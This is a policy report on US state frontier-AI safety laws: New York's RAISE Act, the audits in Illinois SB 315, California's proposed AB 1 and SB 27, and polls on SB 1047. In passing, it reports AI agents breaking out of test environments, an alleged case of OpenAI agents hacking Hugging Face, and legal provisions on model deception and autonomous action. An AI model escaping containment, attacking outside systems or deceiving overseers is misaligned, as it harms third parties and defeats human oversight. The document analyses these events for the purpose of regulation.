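The nonprofits' part in the drafting is less clear. New York bills don't list outside sponsors as California's do, and Transformer's account of the early drafts mentions companies but no nonprofits. Public support is better documented. San Francisco Public Press counted 79 letters to legislators, 73 of them in favor of the bill, from writers including AI safety groups, startups, investors and independent experts. Geoffrey Hinton also backed it. This shows broad support among people who chose to write, but it doesn't identify anyone whose advice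 changed the text.

### What the legislature passed

The Senate passed the bill 58–1 and the Assembly 119–22. Its most important difference from what became SB 53 was that it barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

The text that the New York State Senate published did not make the ban depend on a company's own tests, although Transformer wrote that it applied when those tests revealed an unreasonable risk. The attorney general could therefore have challenged a release that the company's tests had cleared. The ban could also have applied to a model that never left the company, because "deploy" included a developer's own use of a model for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance.

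A developer's safety plan had to describe protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm, a standard that SB 53 does not set. New York's attorney general could also demand a copy of the plan with only the redactions that federal law required.

Developers had 72 hours to report a "safety incident," which included any theft of model weights that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Gounardes's spokesperson said the senator's office considered a theft enough of a red flag to justify a report. San Francisco Public Press presents the rule as Gounardes's way of avoiding California's mistake of requiring a report only after someone is hurt, but New York passed its rule three months before California added that requirement.

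The bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models, whatever their revenue. Transformer cited Safe Superintelligence as a company that only New York's test would cover, because the startup had no product to sell but was thought to be training large models.

Supporters also valued the clause on distillation, which they expected to cover China's DeepSeek. When Hochul proposed removing it, one supporter complained, "They just let China off the hook" (Lapowsky, *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*). This was probably an exaggeration, because even with the clause, the duties applied only to developers that had passed the $100 million total. A company that had copied its rivals cheaply could have stayed below that total.

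### What opponents said about the text

Trade associations and think tanks, including the Chamber of Progress, CCIA and NetChoice, opposed the bill in R Street Institute's May 2025 letter *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. In a June 10 letter to legislative leaders, the AI Alliance (2025), whose members include Meta, IBM and several universities, predicted "a de facto ban" on large open-source models in New York, because developers can't foresee or prevent what other people do with a model they have given away.

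The Alliance had a point about open models, but its letter overstated the legal danger. When another person caused the harm, the bill attributed it to the developer only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security could have prevented it. The Alliance called such tests "untested," which was true for AI, but American courts routinely use similar ones in injury cases. The bill also gave victims no new right to sue.

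Anthropic took no official position. Its co-founder Jack Clark wrote after the vote that some key definitions were too broad or unclear and that the bill could endanger "smaller companies," according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. His complaint about definitions was fair, since the bill counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a kind of safety incident. His complaint about small companies was weaker, because the bill applied only to companies that had spent at least $100 million on computing.

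### Hochul's proposal and the compromise

A New York governor can leave a passed bill with the legislature for months, but must act on it within ten days of receiving it, not counting Sundays. Hochul sent back her edits on Tuesday, December 9, replacing the whole bill with language nearly identical to SB 53. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* confirmed this with people who had seen the document. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources summed up her message as "Take it or leave it."

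Such bargaining was routine, though replacing an entire bill was more than a minor edit. WAMC's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that Hochul was clearing more than 100 bills before the new year and spent weeks negotiating chapter amendments with legislators. The two sides first reached a stalemate on the RAISE Act. Legislators then won several changes to her draft, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), and she signed the bill on December 19.

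| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's December proposal | Enacted in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million in total computing costs | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as proposal |
| Release ban | Yes | No | No |
| Safety plan | Protections that appropriately reduce risk | The developer's general approach | How the developer "handles" risks, "in detail" |
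| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Incidents to report | Evidence of increased risk | Mostly actual harm | Mostly actual harm |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million | No special rule | No special rule |

The 72-hour deadline, the legislators' best-known success, achieves less than it seems to because the final text narrowed which incidents developers must report. Under the June text, the clock started when a developer learned of a theft that increased the risk of critical harm. Under the final text, it starts only if the theft kills or injures someone. The main exception, as in California, is dangerous deception by a model, which a developer must report even if nobody has been hurt.

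The new oversight office may matter more. The enacted text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), creates the office within the Department of Financial Services and lets it write rules, including additional reporting requirements. California's agencies can only recommend most such changes to the legislature. New York's office could perhaps require reports of thefts that cause no harm, but it couldn't restore the release ban, because that was not a reporting rule.

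Large developers must also register with the office, name their major owners and pay its costs. A company that fails to register can be charged $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a firm with $500 million in revenue. Developers need the office's approval for any unusual schedule for reports on internal use, whereas California lets the company choose the schedule.

Copying SB 53 made New York's law stricter in a few respects. It lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50 and imposed basic duties on frontier developers with less revenue. It also brought a phrase from California's academic advisers, "leverage industry expertise," into the law's findings.

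San Francisco Public Press's figure of a 95 percent match with California's law covers only the industry-friendly provisions. Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country," but the New York Law Journal (2025) judged that it did not go substantively further than SB 53. On paper, New York's law is somewhat stronger because of the office and the deadline, but it lacks California's whistleblower rules.

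### An accidental week of the stricter law

Hochul still signed the June text in December, because the agreed changes needed a separate bill. Gounardes and Bores introduced that bill in January, and the Assembly gave it final passage on March 11. The legislature delivered it to Hochul on March 20 and she signed it on March 27, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

The original act was due to take effect on March 19, 90 days after she signed it. New York therefore appears to have had a ban on unreasonably risky AI models for about eight days, until the amendment moved the effective date to January 1, 2027. There is no sign that anyone tried to enforce the ban.

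### Advertisements, text messages and fundraisers

The American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and venture capital firms that includes Andreessen Horowitz, ran the most visible campaign against the bill. Transformer found in state records that the network had signed lobbying contracts in New York worth more than $250,000 by October 2025. One contract called for recruiting people who would "champion responsible AI" through petitions and social media. Since June, the network had also spent more than $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Its Google ads about the RAISE Act appeared more than six million times.

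In the weeks before Hochul's decision, the network texted New Yorkers warnings that the act would lead to job losses. Its web page urged a veto. Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Meta had also concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

The AI Alliance began its own advertisements on November 23, under the title "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth." According to *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025), it spent between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people. Field asked nine of the Alliance's member universities and colleges, including New York University, Cornell and Carnegie Mellon, whether they knew about the campaign. Only Northeastern replied, and it gave no comment. The advertisements are therefore poor evidence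 of what researchers at these universities thought. The bill exempted academic research at accredited universities, so these researchers had little to fear directly from its rules.

Supporters applied pressure too. More than 150 parents asked Hochul to sign the bill without changes, and advocates cited polls in its favor. On October 3, Bores co-hosted a fundraiser that brought in nearly $250,000 for Hochul's reelection campaign. Opponents also raised money for her. Dayen, executive editor of The American Prospect, reported fundraisers by the investor Ron Conway, who had opposed the bill for months, and by Tech:NYC, the city's technology association. Dayen's sources suspected that Hochul had delayed her decision to collect as much money as possible from both sides. Her spokesperson said that donations "have no impact on government decisions."

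OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the version Hochul signed. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that they told The New York Times that similar laws in two large states were good for AI policy. OpenAI's Chris Lehane still preferred a federal standard but called the combination of the two states "a big step in the right direction." Neither company had endorsed the June text. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was funding a super PAC that attacked Bores over the bill.

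### Why did Hochul choose California's text?

The bill's sponsors blamed industry lobbying. Gounardes told San Francisco Public Press that he "felt a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the December negotiations. The strongest evidence for this view is that Hochul proposed what companies had requested, a bill closer to SB 53. Axios reported that AI companies and startups had been suggesting such a bill, and a Tech:NYC representative had told The New York Times the same.

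But many opponents wanted a veto and didn't get one. Lapowsky's two sources also said Hochul's draft went further than Tech:NYC had asked, and that the association had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording. If they were right, her office was not simply passing on the association's requests. Hochul took money from both sides, so the donations don't settle the matter either.

Hochul said the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states." Matching laws spare companies from following two sets of rules, and they weaken the complaint about a "patchwork" of state laws that President Trump was using to justify federal preemption. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she also objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity." This could explain why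 she removed the release ban, which depended on the meaning of "unreasonable," but it can't explain the smaller fines, since the original $10 million was as specific as the $1 million that replaced it.

Hochul followed California again in September 2026, this time toward stricter rules. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported that she said the state could look into requiring a "kill switch" for AI. Newsom had recently proposed one too. This makes it more believable that she wanted to stay close to California in 2025, though several AI agents had broken out of their test environments before she spoke, which gave her a separate reason to consider a kill switch.

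The compromise suggests that matching California was not the governor's only aim. She accepted a different reporting deadline, a new office and a registration system, all of which give companies a second set of rules to follow. But she resisted the release ban and the large fines, which could have cost developers the most. She seems to have been more concerned about the industry's objections than about uniformity itself, though the two motives are hard to separate because the industry was asking for uniform laws.

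Bores and Gounardes agreed for another reason, probably that they preferred a weaker law to none. They risked getting none because Hochul had reportedly threatened a veto, and the bill would also have died if she had not acted by the end of the year. Both June votes exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but New York's legislature very rarely overrides one.

Once Hochul had signed the bill, the legislature could have refused to pass the amendment and let the stricter law take effect. But Gounardes's spokesperson said that failing to pass it would mean legislators were "not doing our jobs correctly." Breaking the agreement with Hochul would also have made it harder to bargain with her over later bills, including the stronger AI rules Gounardes said he still intended to seek.

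## Why did Illinois require independent audits when California and New York did not?

Illinois probably kept its audit requirement because OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and because California and New York had already settled most of its other rules. In 2025, legislators in both states wrote yearly audits into their bills but removed them before the final votes.

### What the auditor checks

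*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), an alert from the law firm Skadden, describes the yearly audits that Illinois's SB 315 will require. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety, follow generally accepted auditing standards, and assess the company's internal controls. The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

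Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. The auditor would check that the company ran the tests and acted on the results as promised, but would not evaluate whether the tests were any good. Scott Wisor, policy director of Secure AI Project, told Springfield Business Journal after the signing that a company could follow its plan exactly and its model could still be "a risky thing to have out in the world."

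Vague promises are also a problem for audits. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that some published frameworks contain statements such as "we may also solicit external expert input," which nobody can meaningfully audit. Audits could even encourage vagueness, since a company that makes fewer specific promises has fewer to break. SB 315 limits this by requiring frameworks to cover ten topics, but the company still decides how specific to be.

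### The audit clause in earlier bills

The table follows the provision through each bill, along with later proposals for outside checks.

| Bill | Outside check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Audits "as appropriate" in March 2024; yearly from 2028 in June; yearly from 2026 in the final text | Newsom vetoed the bill |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Yearly audits from the date the law took effect | Removed by June 9, 2025, before the votes |
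| SB 53 (California) | Yearly audits from 2030, added in July 2025 | Removed by September 5, 2025 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Yearly audits from 2028 | Enacted July 2026 |
| S10373 (New York) | Yearly verification, by state-accredited verifiers from 2029 | Introduced May 2026; in committee |
| AB 1 (California) | Evaluators whom the state assigns to work inside large developers | Introduced December 2026 |
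| SB 27 (California) | Independent verification of monthly reports | Introduced December 2026 |

The Assembly's privacy committee had delayed SB 53's audits until 2030 because of complaints that there were too few qualified evaluators. The public record doesn't show who asked Wiener to remove the audits.

### Did New York's bill ever require audits?

Secondary sources give conflicting accounts of the audit requirement in New York's bill. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* reported that the version awaiting Governor Hochul's decision required third-party audits. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights wrote that New York "initially passed" such a requirement and later removed it. Springfield Business Journal wrote that New York required a single audit, when a developer became large enough for the law to cover it.

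The bill's versions contradict all three. Assembly Member Alex Bores's first text, which the New York State Senate dates to March 5, 2025, required an audit every year, starting when the law took effect or 90 days after a developer first qualified. The 90-day rule may be the source of the claim that the bill required a single audit. The first Senate version, dated March 27, also mentioned an "audit report". Open States, a website that tracks state bills, lists amended versions dated June 3 and June 9. Both chambers passed the June 9 version, which has no audit requirement. Legislators therefore dropped the requirement before either chamber voted, so Hochul could not have removed it in December.

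The abandoned New York clause went further than Illinois's law. Its auditor would have checked compliance with a whole section of the bill, including the ban on risky releases, and so would have had to judge whether a model was too dangerous to release as well as whether the company had kept its promises. The maximum penalty for skipping the audit would have been 5 percent of the developer's total spending on computing to train its frontier models, which came to at least $5 million for any company the bill covered. For a repeat violation, the maximum would have been 15 percent, or at least $15 million.

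Bores later said that the industry had refused to accept audits. The clause disappeared while he was still negotiating the text, which fits his account but doesn't show which companies objected.

New York State Senator Andrew Gounardes tried to bring audits back on May 15, 2026, six days before the Illinois Senate voted on SB 315. His bill, reproduced in Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits*, would require outside verifiers to check more than Illinois's auditors do. The verifiers would also report where a framework is too unclear to assess, whether the company's redactions were lawful, and whether its public statements about catastrophic risk matched their findings. Developers could choose their own verifiers until 2029, but after that they would have to choose from a list of verifiers accredited by New York's new AI office.

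In a memo on the bill, Gounardes argued that the attorney general may lack the resources to investigate every covered company, and that developers cut corners when they think their rivals are. He compared the audits to the audited financial statements that large developers already publish. The comparison is fair when an auditor is checking whether a company followed its plan, but accountants have detailed common standards for financial statements, and nobody has written equivalents for AI safety frameworks.

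### How SB 315 passed

Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, both Democrats from Chicago's northern suburbs, sponsored SB 315. They modeled it on the California and New York laws. In May 2026, the Senate passed it with five Republicans opposed, and the House passed it unanimously.

Most of the argument over the bill was about audits. At a committee hearing on May 20, Ninia Linero of TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress also opposed the bill, calling the audits premature. The NYU Stern Center answered that developers and auditors had until 2028 to prepare, and that the requirement would encourage people to develop auditing methods. TechNet's concern about subjectivity was reasonable, because deciding whether a company has "substantially"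 complied with a loosely worded plan takes judgment. The objection would have been much stronger against New York's first draft, which asked auditors to assess the danger itself.

Secure AI Project supported the audits and helped shape the bill. Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that later amendments addressed concerns from Secure AI Project, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency. The amendments clarified who could serve as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. The article doesn't identify whose concerns led to which change. Neither it nor Capitol News Illinois' report on the signing mentions Encode, so any work Encode did on the bill was less visible than Secure AI Project's.

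Other amendments moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 and stated that private citizens could not sue under the act. Large developers would also have to register with the state and pay fees to cover its costs. In the final law, the 2028 date applies to the frameworks and audits, and a developer that fails to have an audit faces the same fines as for other violations.

The law also prevents a weaker federal standard from replacing the audits. Like California and New York, Illinois lets developers follow an approved federal standard instead of some state requirements. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois also requires that the standard include audits at least as rigorous as its own. Congress could still override the law directly.

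### Why did the audits survive in Illinois?

The biggest difference between the states was the developers' position. In 2024, Anthropic told Newsom it was worried about SB 1047's audit rules, and in 2025 it endorsed SB 53 only after the audit clause was gone. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 altogether. But both companies supported SB 315 throughout its passage, according to Capitol News Illinois, and Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez praised its "enforceable accountability." Because two of the companies facing audits supported the bill, trade associations had a harder time arguing that audits were unworkable.

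The companies' support may not have saved the clause, since they may have expected the bill to pass anyway and preferred to influence its details. The audits had also become easier to accept because they no longer covered a ban on risky releases. But a modest audit requirement was not enough by itself, since California dropped the audits from SB 53 even though they were similarly narrow and would not have started until 2030.

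The two earlier laws also made it easier for Illinois to require audits. By the spring of 2026, SB 53 already required developers to publish frameworks, which gave auditors something to check. Illinois used the same definitions and thresholds, so the audits were the main new burden. In April, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a state Senate committee that the company preferred federal leadership but saw a role for Illinois, California and New York in "advancing aligned frameworks." OpenAI supported the audits even though neither of the other states required them, which suggests that uniform rules were not its only concern and that it did not expect the audits to be very costly.

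Didech also cited the supply of auditors. He said legislators had looked into whether anyone could do the work and found both small specialist firms and large international accounting firms. That made them "comfortable keeping it in the bill," he said, which suggests they had considered removing the audit requirement.

Researchers are less confident about the supply of auditors. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the pool of qualified evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with developers' staff and contractors. Evaluators and developers often share social networks and ideas about AI risk, so an auditor may miss the same problems the company missed. Kalkar and colleagues work for organizations that promote or carry out AI evaluation, so they have a reason to want more investment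 in the field but not to exaggerate its weaknesses. Both accounts could be right, because an accounting firm can check whether a company followed its procedures without knowing how to test a model for dangerous abilities. Still, California's committee had responded to the shortage by delaying audits, not by rejecting them, so a better supply can't fully explain why Illinois acted differently.

Governor JB Pritzker's support removed one obstacle. On the day the House voted, he said he looked forward to signing the bill, whereas Hochul had replaced most of the RAISE Act and Newsom's office had negotiated the final cuts to SB 53. Pritzker's administration may have settled its concerns earlier, since the emergency management agency, which answers to him, had already obtained changes. But his support can't explain why Illinois differed from New York, where the audit requirement was dropped six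 months before Hochul proposed her version.

Events may have mattered too. Didech cited an AI-assisted attack on a water utility and alluded to Mythos, an Anthropic model the company had considered too dangerous to release publicly because of its hacking ability. Gounardes's memo made a similar argument about models that can find serious security flaws on their own. Neither legislator could have used these examples in the spring of 2025.

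Secure AI Project's work alone doesn't explain the different outcomes, because the group also sponsored SB 53, which lost its audit requirement. The group may have kept audits under discussion and helped write a workable version of the requirement, but it succeeded only when developers and the governor were also willing to accept one.

### Certified verifiers in California

In September 2026, California enacted SB 813, which lets the state certify "independent verification organizations," outside bodies that assess whether an AI system meets safety criteria. Hinton, Bengio and other academics had endorsed an earlier version of the bill in 2025. To be certified, an organization must show the state's Government Operations Agency that it has expertise, independence and documented methods. Organizations that want certification must obtain it by 2028, but no developer has to hire one. A companion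 law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

The nonprofit Fathom helped develop the concept of a verification organization. Kalkar and colleagues take their definition partly from Fathom's work and cite its polling as evidence of public support.

A voluntary system works only if developers have a reason to use it. Connecticut's pilot program, created in May 2026 for up to five such organizations, offers verified companies some help with their evidence if someone sues them. Kalkar and colleagues list no similar benefit in California's law. Developers might still want verification to reassure customers or insurers, but those with problems to hide would have the least reason to volunteer.

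Illinois requires audits but names no agency to decide who is qualified to perform them, so developers will choose their own auditors, subject to the law's rules on competence and conflicts of interest. California's registry and certification could help these developers find suitable auditors, although an organization that is good at testing models isn't necessarily good at auditing a company's compliance.

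Kalkar and colleagues object more broadly that laws like these, by focusing on catastrophic risk, let developers set the agenda and neglect more common harms, such as those from AI tools that screen job applicants. They also report that developers have given evaluators limited access to information and very little time. Illinois's audits only partly address these concerns, because auditors check compliance with a framework whose thresholds and safeguards the developer chose.

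### The December 2026 proposals

On December 7, 2026, California legislators introduced two bills that would go well beyond Illinois's audits. Encode, Secure AI Project and Attorney General Rob Bonta sponsored both. Bonta had recently sued OpenAI, claiming that it failed to secure and monitor models during testing and that its AI agents then hacked Hugging Face.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had added audits to SB 53 in 2025, wrote the first bill, AB 1. Her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says it is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack met SB 53's reporting threshold. The bill would clearly cover such incidents and shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 24 hours, or one hour when lives are at imminent risk. Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well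 as before releasing it.

Under AB 1, the state would also assign evaluators to work inside large developers. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised outside evaluators similar access in September 2026, but on terms the companies largely controlled. Letting the state choose the evaluators would remove a conflict of interest in Illinois's system, where the company picks its auditor. The bill defines a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on research, regardless of revenue, so, like New York's original bill, it could cover a company that sells nothing.

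State Senator Josh Becker's more ambitious SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would require large developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would verify the figures, according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. The bill would also limit the computing power that developers can use for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI.

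The Governor's Office of Emergency Services could adjust the limits, delay the internal use of models that automate AI research, and require that a minimum share of computing go toward reducing risks. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that the office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options. The bill targets the five fastest-moving developers, and the office would review their limits every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

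Supporters of SB 27 say that competition keeps companies from slowing down on their own. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, said at the bill's launch that companies were "not willing to risk falling behind." A limit on all the leading developers in California would reduce that pressure, though it would not bind foreign competitors. Verification would also be harder than in Illinois because much AI research improves both safety and capability. A developer could move work from one category to the other, and evaluators would have to judge whether the developer had labeled its work honestly.

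Some developers' employees have supported the bills, which is different from a company endorsement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports both bills, lists several of these employees in a post on the texts (Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*), including OpenAI's Jason Wolfe, who backs both. Another OpenAI employee, known online as Roon, liked AB 1 but worried about SB 27's limits on shares of computing power. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he hoped Google would support the bills.

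Mowshowitz wrote that he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 a year earlier because he feared the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. The legislature will take up the bills in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to persuade a new governor, Xavier Becerra. He and Newsom have both backed new AI rules, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026), but that doesn't commit Becerra to signing either bill.

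## What do polls commissioned by advocates and opponents show?

Pollsters surveyed voters about SB 1047 at least eight times in 2024. Seven polls found majority support, between 59 and 78 percent. The eighth, which the California Chamber of Commerce promoted, found 28 percent for the bill and 46 percent against it. Public opinion is unlikely to have swung that far within a few months, so most of the gap probably comes from what pollsters told people before asking their opinion.

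### Who paid, and what they asked

The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, a sponsor of the bill, commissioned the first poll, according to The American Prospect. The results appear in David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors strict AI regulation, ran polls in July and August. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) reproduces the July questions, and the AI Policy Institute's *Poll* summarizes results from early August.

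Rosenblatt (2024) reported the opposing poll for the firm Bold Decision in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*. He does not name a client, but the Chamber promoted the poll and defended its wording. In September, a national affiliate of another sponsor hired YouGov to run a poll, and the questions are in Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). That same week, the AI Policy Institute ran a poll that its director, Daniel Colson, had written with Dean Ball, the policy researcher who had debated against the bill. The institute published the results as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

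| Sponsor and pollster | Dates (2024) and sample | What respondents learned about the bill | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund; David Binder Research | May 18–22; 800 likely California voters | Companies must "test for safety risks before releasing" powerful AI and add "reasonable safeguards"; no opposing argument | 77% | No figure |
| AI Policy Institute | July 9; 1,000 Californians | Companies must "conduct safety tests" and face liability for catastrophic harm; arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
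| AI Policy Institute | August 4–5; 1,000 California voters | Safety tests and liability; further questions gave both sides' arguments and tested Anthropic's changes | 65% | 25% |
| California Chamber of Commerce; Bold Decision | August 9–12; 1,005 likely California voters | A new agency would "determine how AI models can be developed"; startups could owe "tens of millions of dollars in fines"; no supporting argument | 28% | 46% |
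| Economic Security Project Action; YouGov | September 11–13; 1,136 registered voters nationwide | Binder's description, plus a remark that the bill "could have national impacts" | 78% | 12% |
| AI Policy Institute with Dean Ball | September 13–14; 1,018 likely California voters | Developers must adopt "safety protocols," conduct audits and certify compliance; arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

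The other two polls also found majorities in favor. The American Prospect reported 70 percent support in a third AI Policy Institute poll, released in late August. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) cited 75 percent support among California's Latino voters in a Latino Community Foundation poll.

### Why did the Chamber's poll come out so differently?

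Before mentioning SB 1047, the Chamber's pollster told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years, when the state had about 18 million jobs. He then asked how important it was for the state to lead the AI industry, and 80 percent called it very or somewhat important. The next question described SB 1047 as a burden that might drive companies and jobs out of the state.

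This sequence probably produced an order effect, in which an earlier question changes the answers to a later one. Someone who has just agreed that California must lead in AI would feel inconsistent supporting a bill that supposedly drives AI companies away.

The description was also one-sided. It mentioned fines, state control and departing companies but left out safety tests and catastrophes, so respondents couldn't tell what the bill was for. Binder's description was one-sided in the other direction. It said the bill could help prevent attacks on the power grid and the creation of biological weapons, but didn't mention costs, startups or companies leaving.

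The warning about companies leaving can't by itself explain the Chamber's result. The AI Policy Institute's July question included the same warning and added that small and open-source developers might suffer most, yet 59 percent supported the bill. The July respondents had also heard about the dangers the bill was meant to reduce. The Chamber's poll also offered "neutral" as an answer, which 26 percent chose.

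Binder's description omitted a lot, but the Chamber's was also misleading. SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold excluded almost every company that voters would think of as a small startup. Denise Davis of the Chamber told The American Prospect that the question drew on the bill's language about penalties. The question's descriptions of the fines and the new agency matched the July text, but Senator Wiener had removed the agency by the time the Chamber promoted the poll in late August.

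Wiener said the Chamber's poll used a "manipulative push poll question" about "a made-up bill no one is authoring." Strictly defined, a push poll is a mass calling campaign disguised as a survey, and a sample of 1,005 is too small for that. The poll is better understood as a test of which arguments work against the bill. It shows that voters could turn against SB 1047 if they heard only the opponents' case, but it does not show that most Californians opposed the bill.

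### How firm was the support?

Many voters probably knew little about the bill. In the July poll, 22 percent were unsure whether they supported it even after reading both sides' arguments, and 38 percent were unsure how their legislators should vote. When people have no settled opinion, their answers depend largely on how the pollster describes the bill.

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a pollster proposes, may also have raised support. Respondents in July favored every provision the institute asked about, from emergency shutdown (73 percent) to a public computing platform (54 percent). Each question presented one reasonable-sounding rule without mentioning its drawbacks. Acquiescence has limits, though, since only 28 percent agreed with the bill as the Chamber described it.

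When YouGov's poll offered a "not sure" option, 78 percent of respondents supported the bill, 12 percent opposed it and 10 percent were unsure. The next question allowed only two answers, and 80 percent wanted Governor Newsom to sign the bill while 20 percent wanted him to reject it. Opposition rose by eight points and support by two, which suggests that unsure voters leaned against the bill. Economic Security Project Action put the 80 percent figure in its headline. The sample was national, and most respondents lived in states that would lose nothing if companies left California.

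### What did the joint poll fix?

Colson and Ball wrote their poll after critics had objected to earlier ones. Their first question listed several of the bill's requirements, including audits, and said the bill would create a state board and let the attorney general sue. It then gave the opponents' case, that the bill might harm open-source AI and concentrate power in a few companies, followed by the supporters' case about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Respondents favored the bill 62 percent to 25, close to July's 59 to 20, when the supporters' case came first. The order of the arguments therefore seems to have mattered little.

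The supporters' lead fell from 37 points to 26 when the pollsters asked which side's arguments respondents agreed with, then to 15 when a later question named prominent people and groups on each side. The named supporters included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, and the critics included Nancy Pelosi.

Most of the last drop came from Democrats, whose agreement with supporters fell from 61 to 50 percent, while Republicans' barely changed. Pelosi's name or Musk's may have discouraged Democrats. Mentioning Hinton and Bengio produced no visible gain, but the question also named many other people and changed the arguments, so it can't isolate the effect of the academics' endorsements.

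The joint poll also has weaknesses. Its main question did not mention companies leaving, one of the opponents' most common arguments, and it gave the bill's official title, which includes the words "Safe and Secure Innovation." Even so, the poll probably provides the best available estimate of support for SB 1047. About six in ten California voters supported the bill after a short, reasonably fair description, though many of them could still change their minds.

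### Did voters reject Anthropic's changes?

The AI Policy Institute's early August poll measured support for changes that Anthropic had requested two weeks earlier. Respondents preferred enforcement before harm occurs over liability only afterward, by 69 percent to 17, and broad whistleblower protections over narrow ones by the same margin. They favored keeping the Frontier Model Division by 56 percent to 16. Colson concluded that Californians opposed Anthropic's "attempts to water it down."

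The first of these questions simplified Anthropic's proposal, which would still have allowed some enforcement before a catastrophe.

Another question was whether companies should be able to redact their public protocols, and 51 percent said no. The bill did not yet require developers to publish their protocols, so Anthropic's request would have given voters more information, but the question made it sound like a restriction.

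### Polls on the RAISE Act, SB 53 and preemption

The best-known poll on New York's bill found 84 percent in favor and 8 percent against. Shelter (2025), in *NEW POLL*, reported that his firm, Beacon Research, interviewed 1,002 registered voters online in May 2025. His article appeared as "sponsored content" and did not say who paid for it or the poll. It described the bill much as Binder described SB 1047, mentioning tests and "reasonable safeguards" but no costs. It did not print the survey question, so readers can't tell whether respondents were given any opposing argument.

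The subgroup figures also look odd. Shelter reported 90 percent support among white voters, 97 percent among Black voters and 79 percent among Hispanic voters. Support among everyone else would have to be far lower for the total to be only 84 percent. Beacon is an established firm that also helps run polls for Fox News (2026), so the lack of detail is a better reason for caution than the pollster's reputation.

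There seems to be no comparable public poll on SB 53 from before it passed. The closest substitute came a year later, when Tech Oversight Project (2026) reported that 56 percent of surveyed voters in Representative Jay Obernolte's California district opposed his efforts to weaken the state's laws on catastrophic AI risk. Few people like to hear that someone is weakening a safety law, and the group was campaigning against Obernolte's bill.

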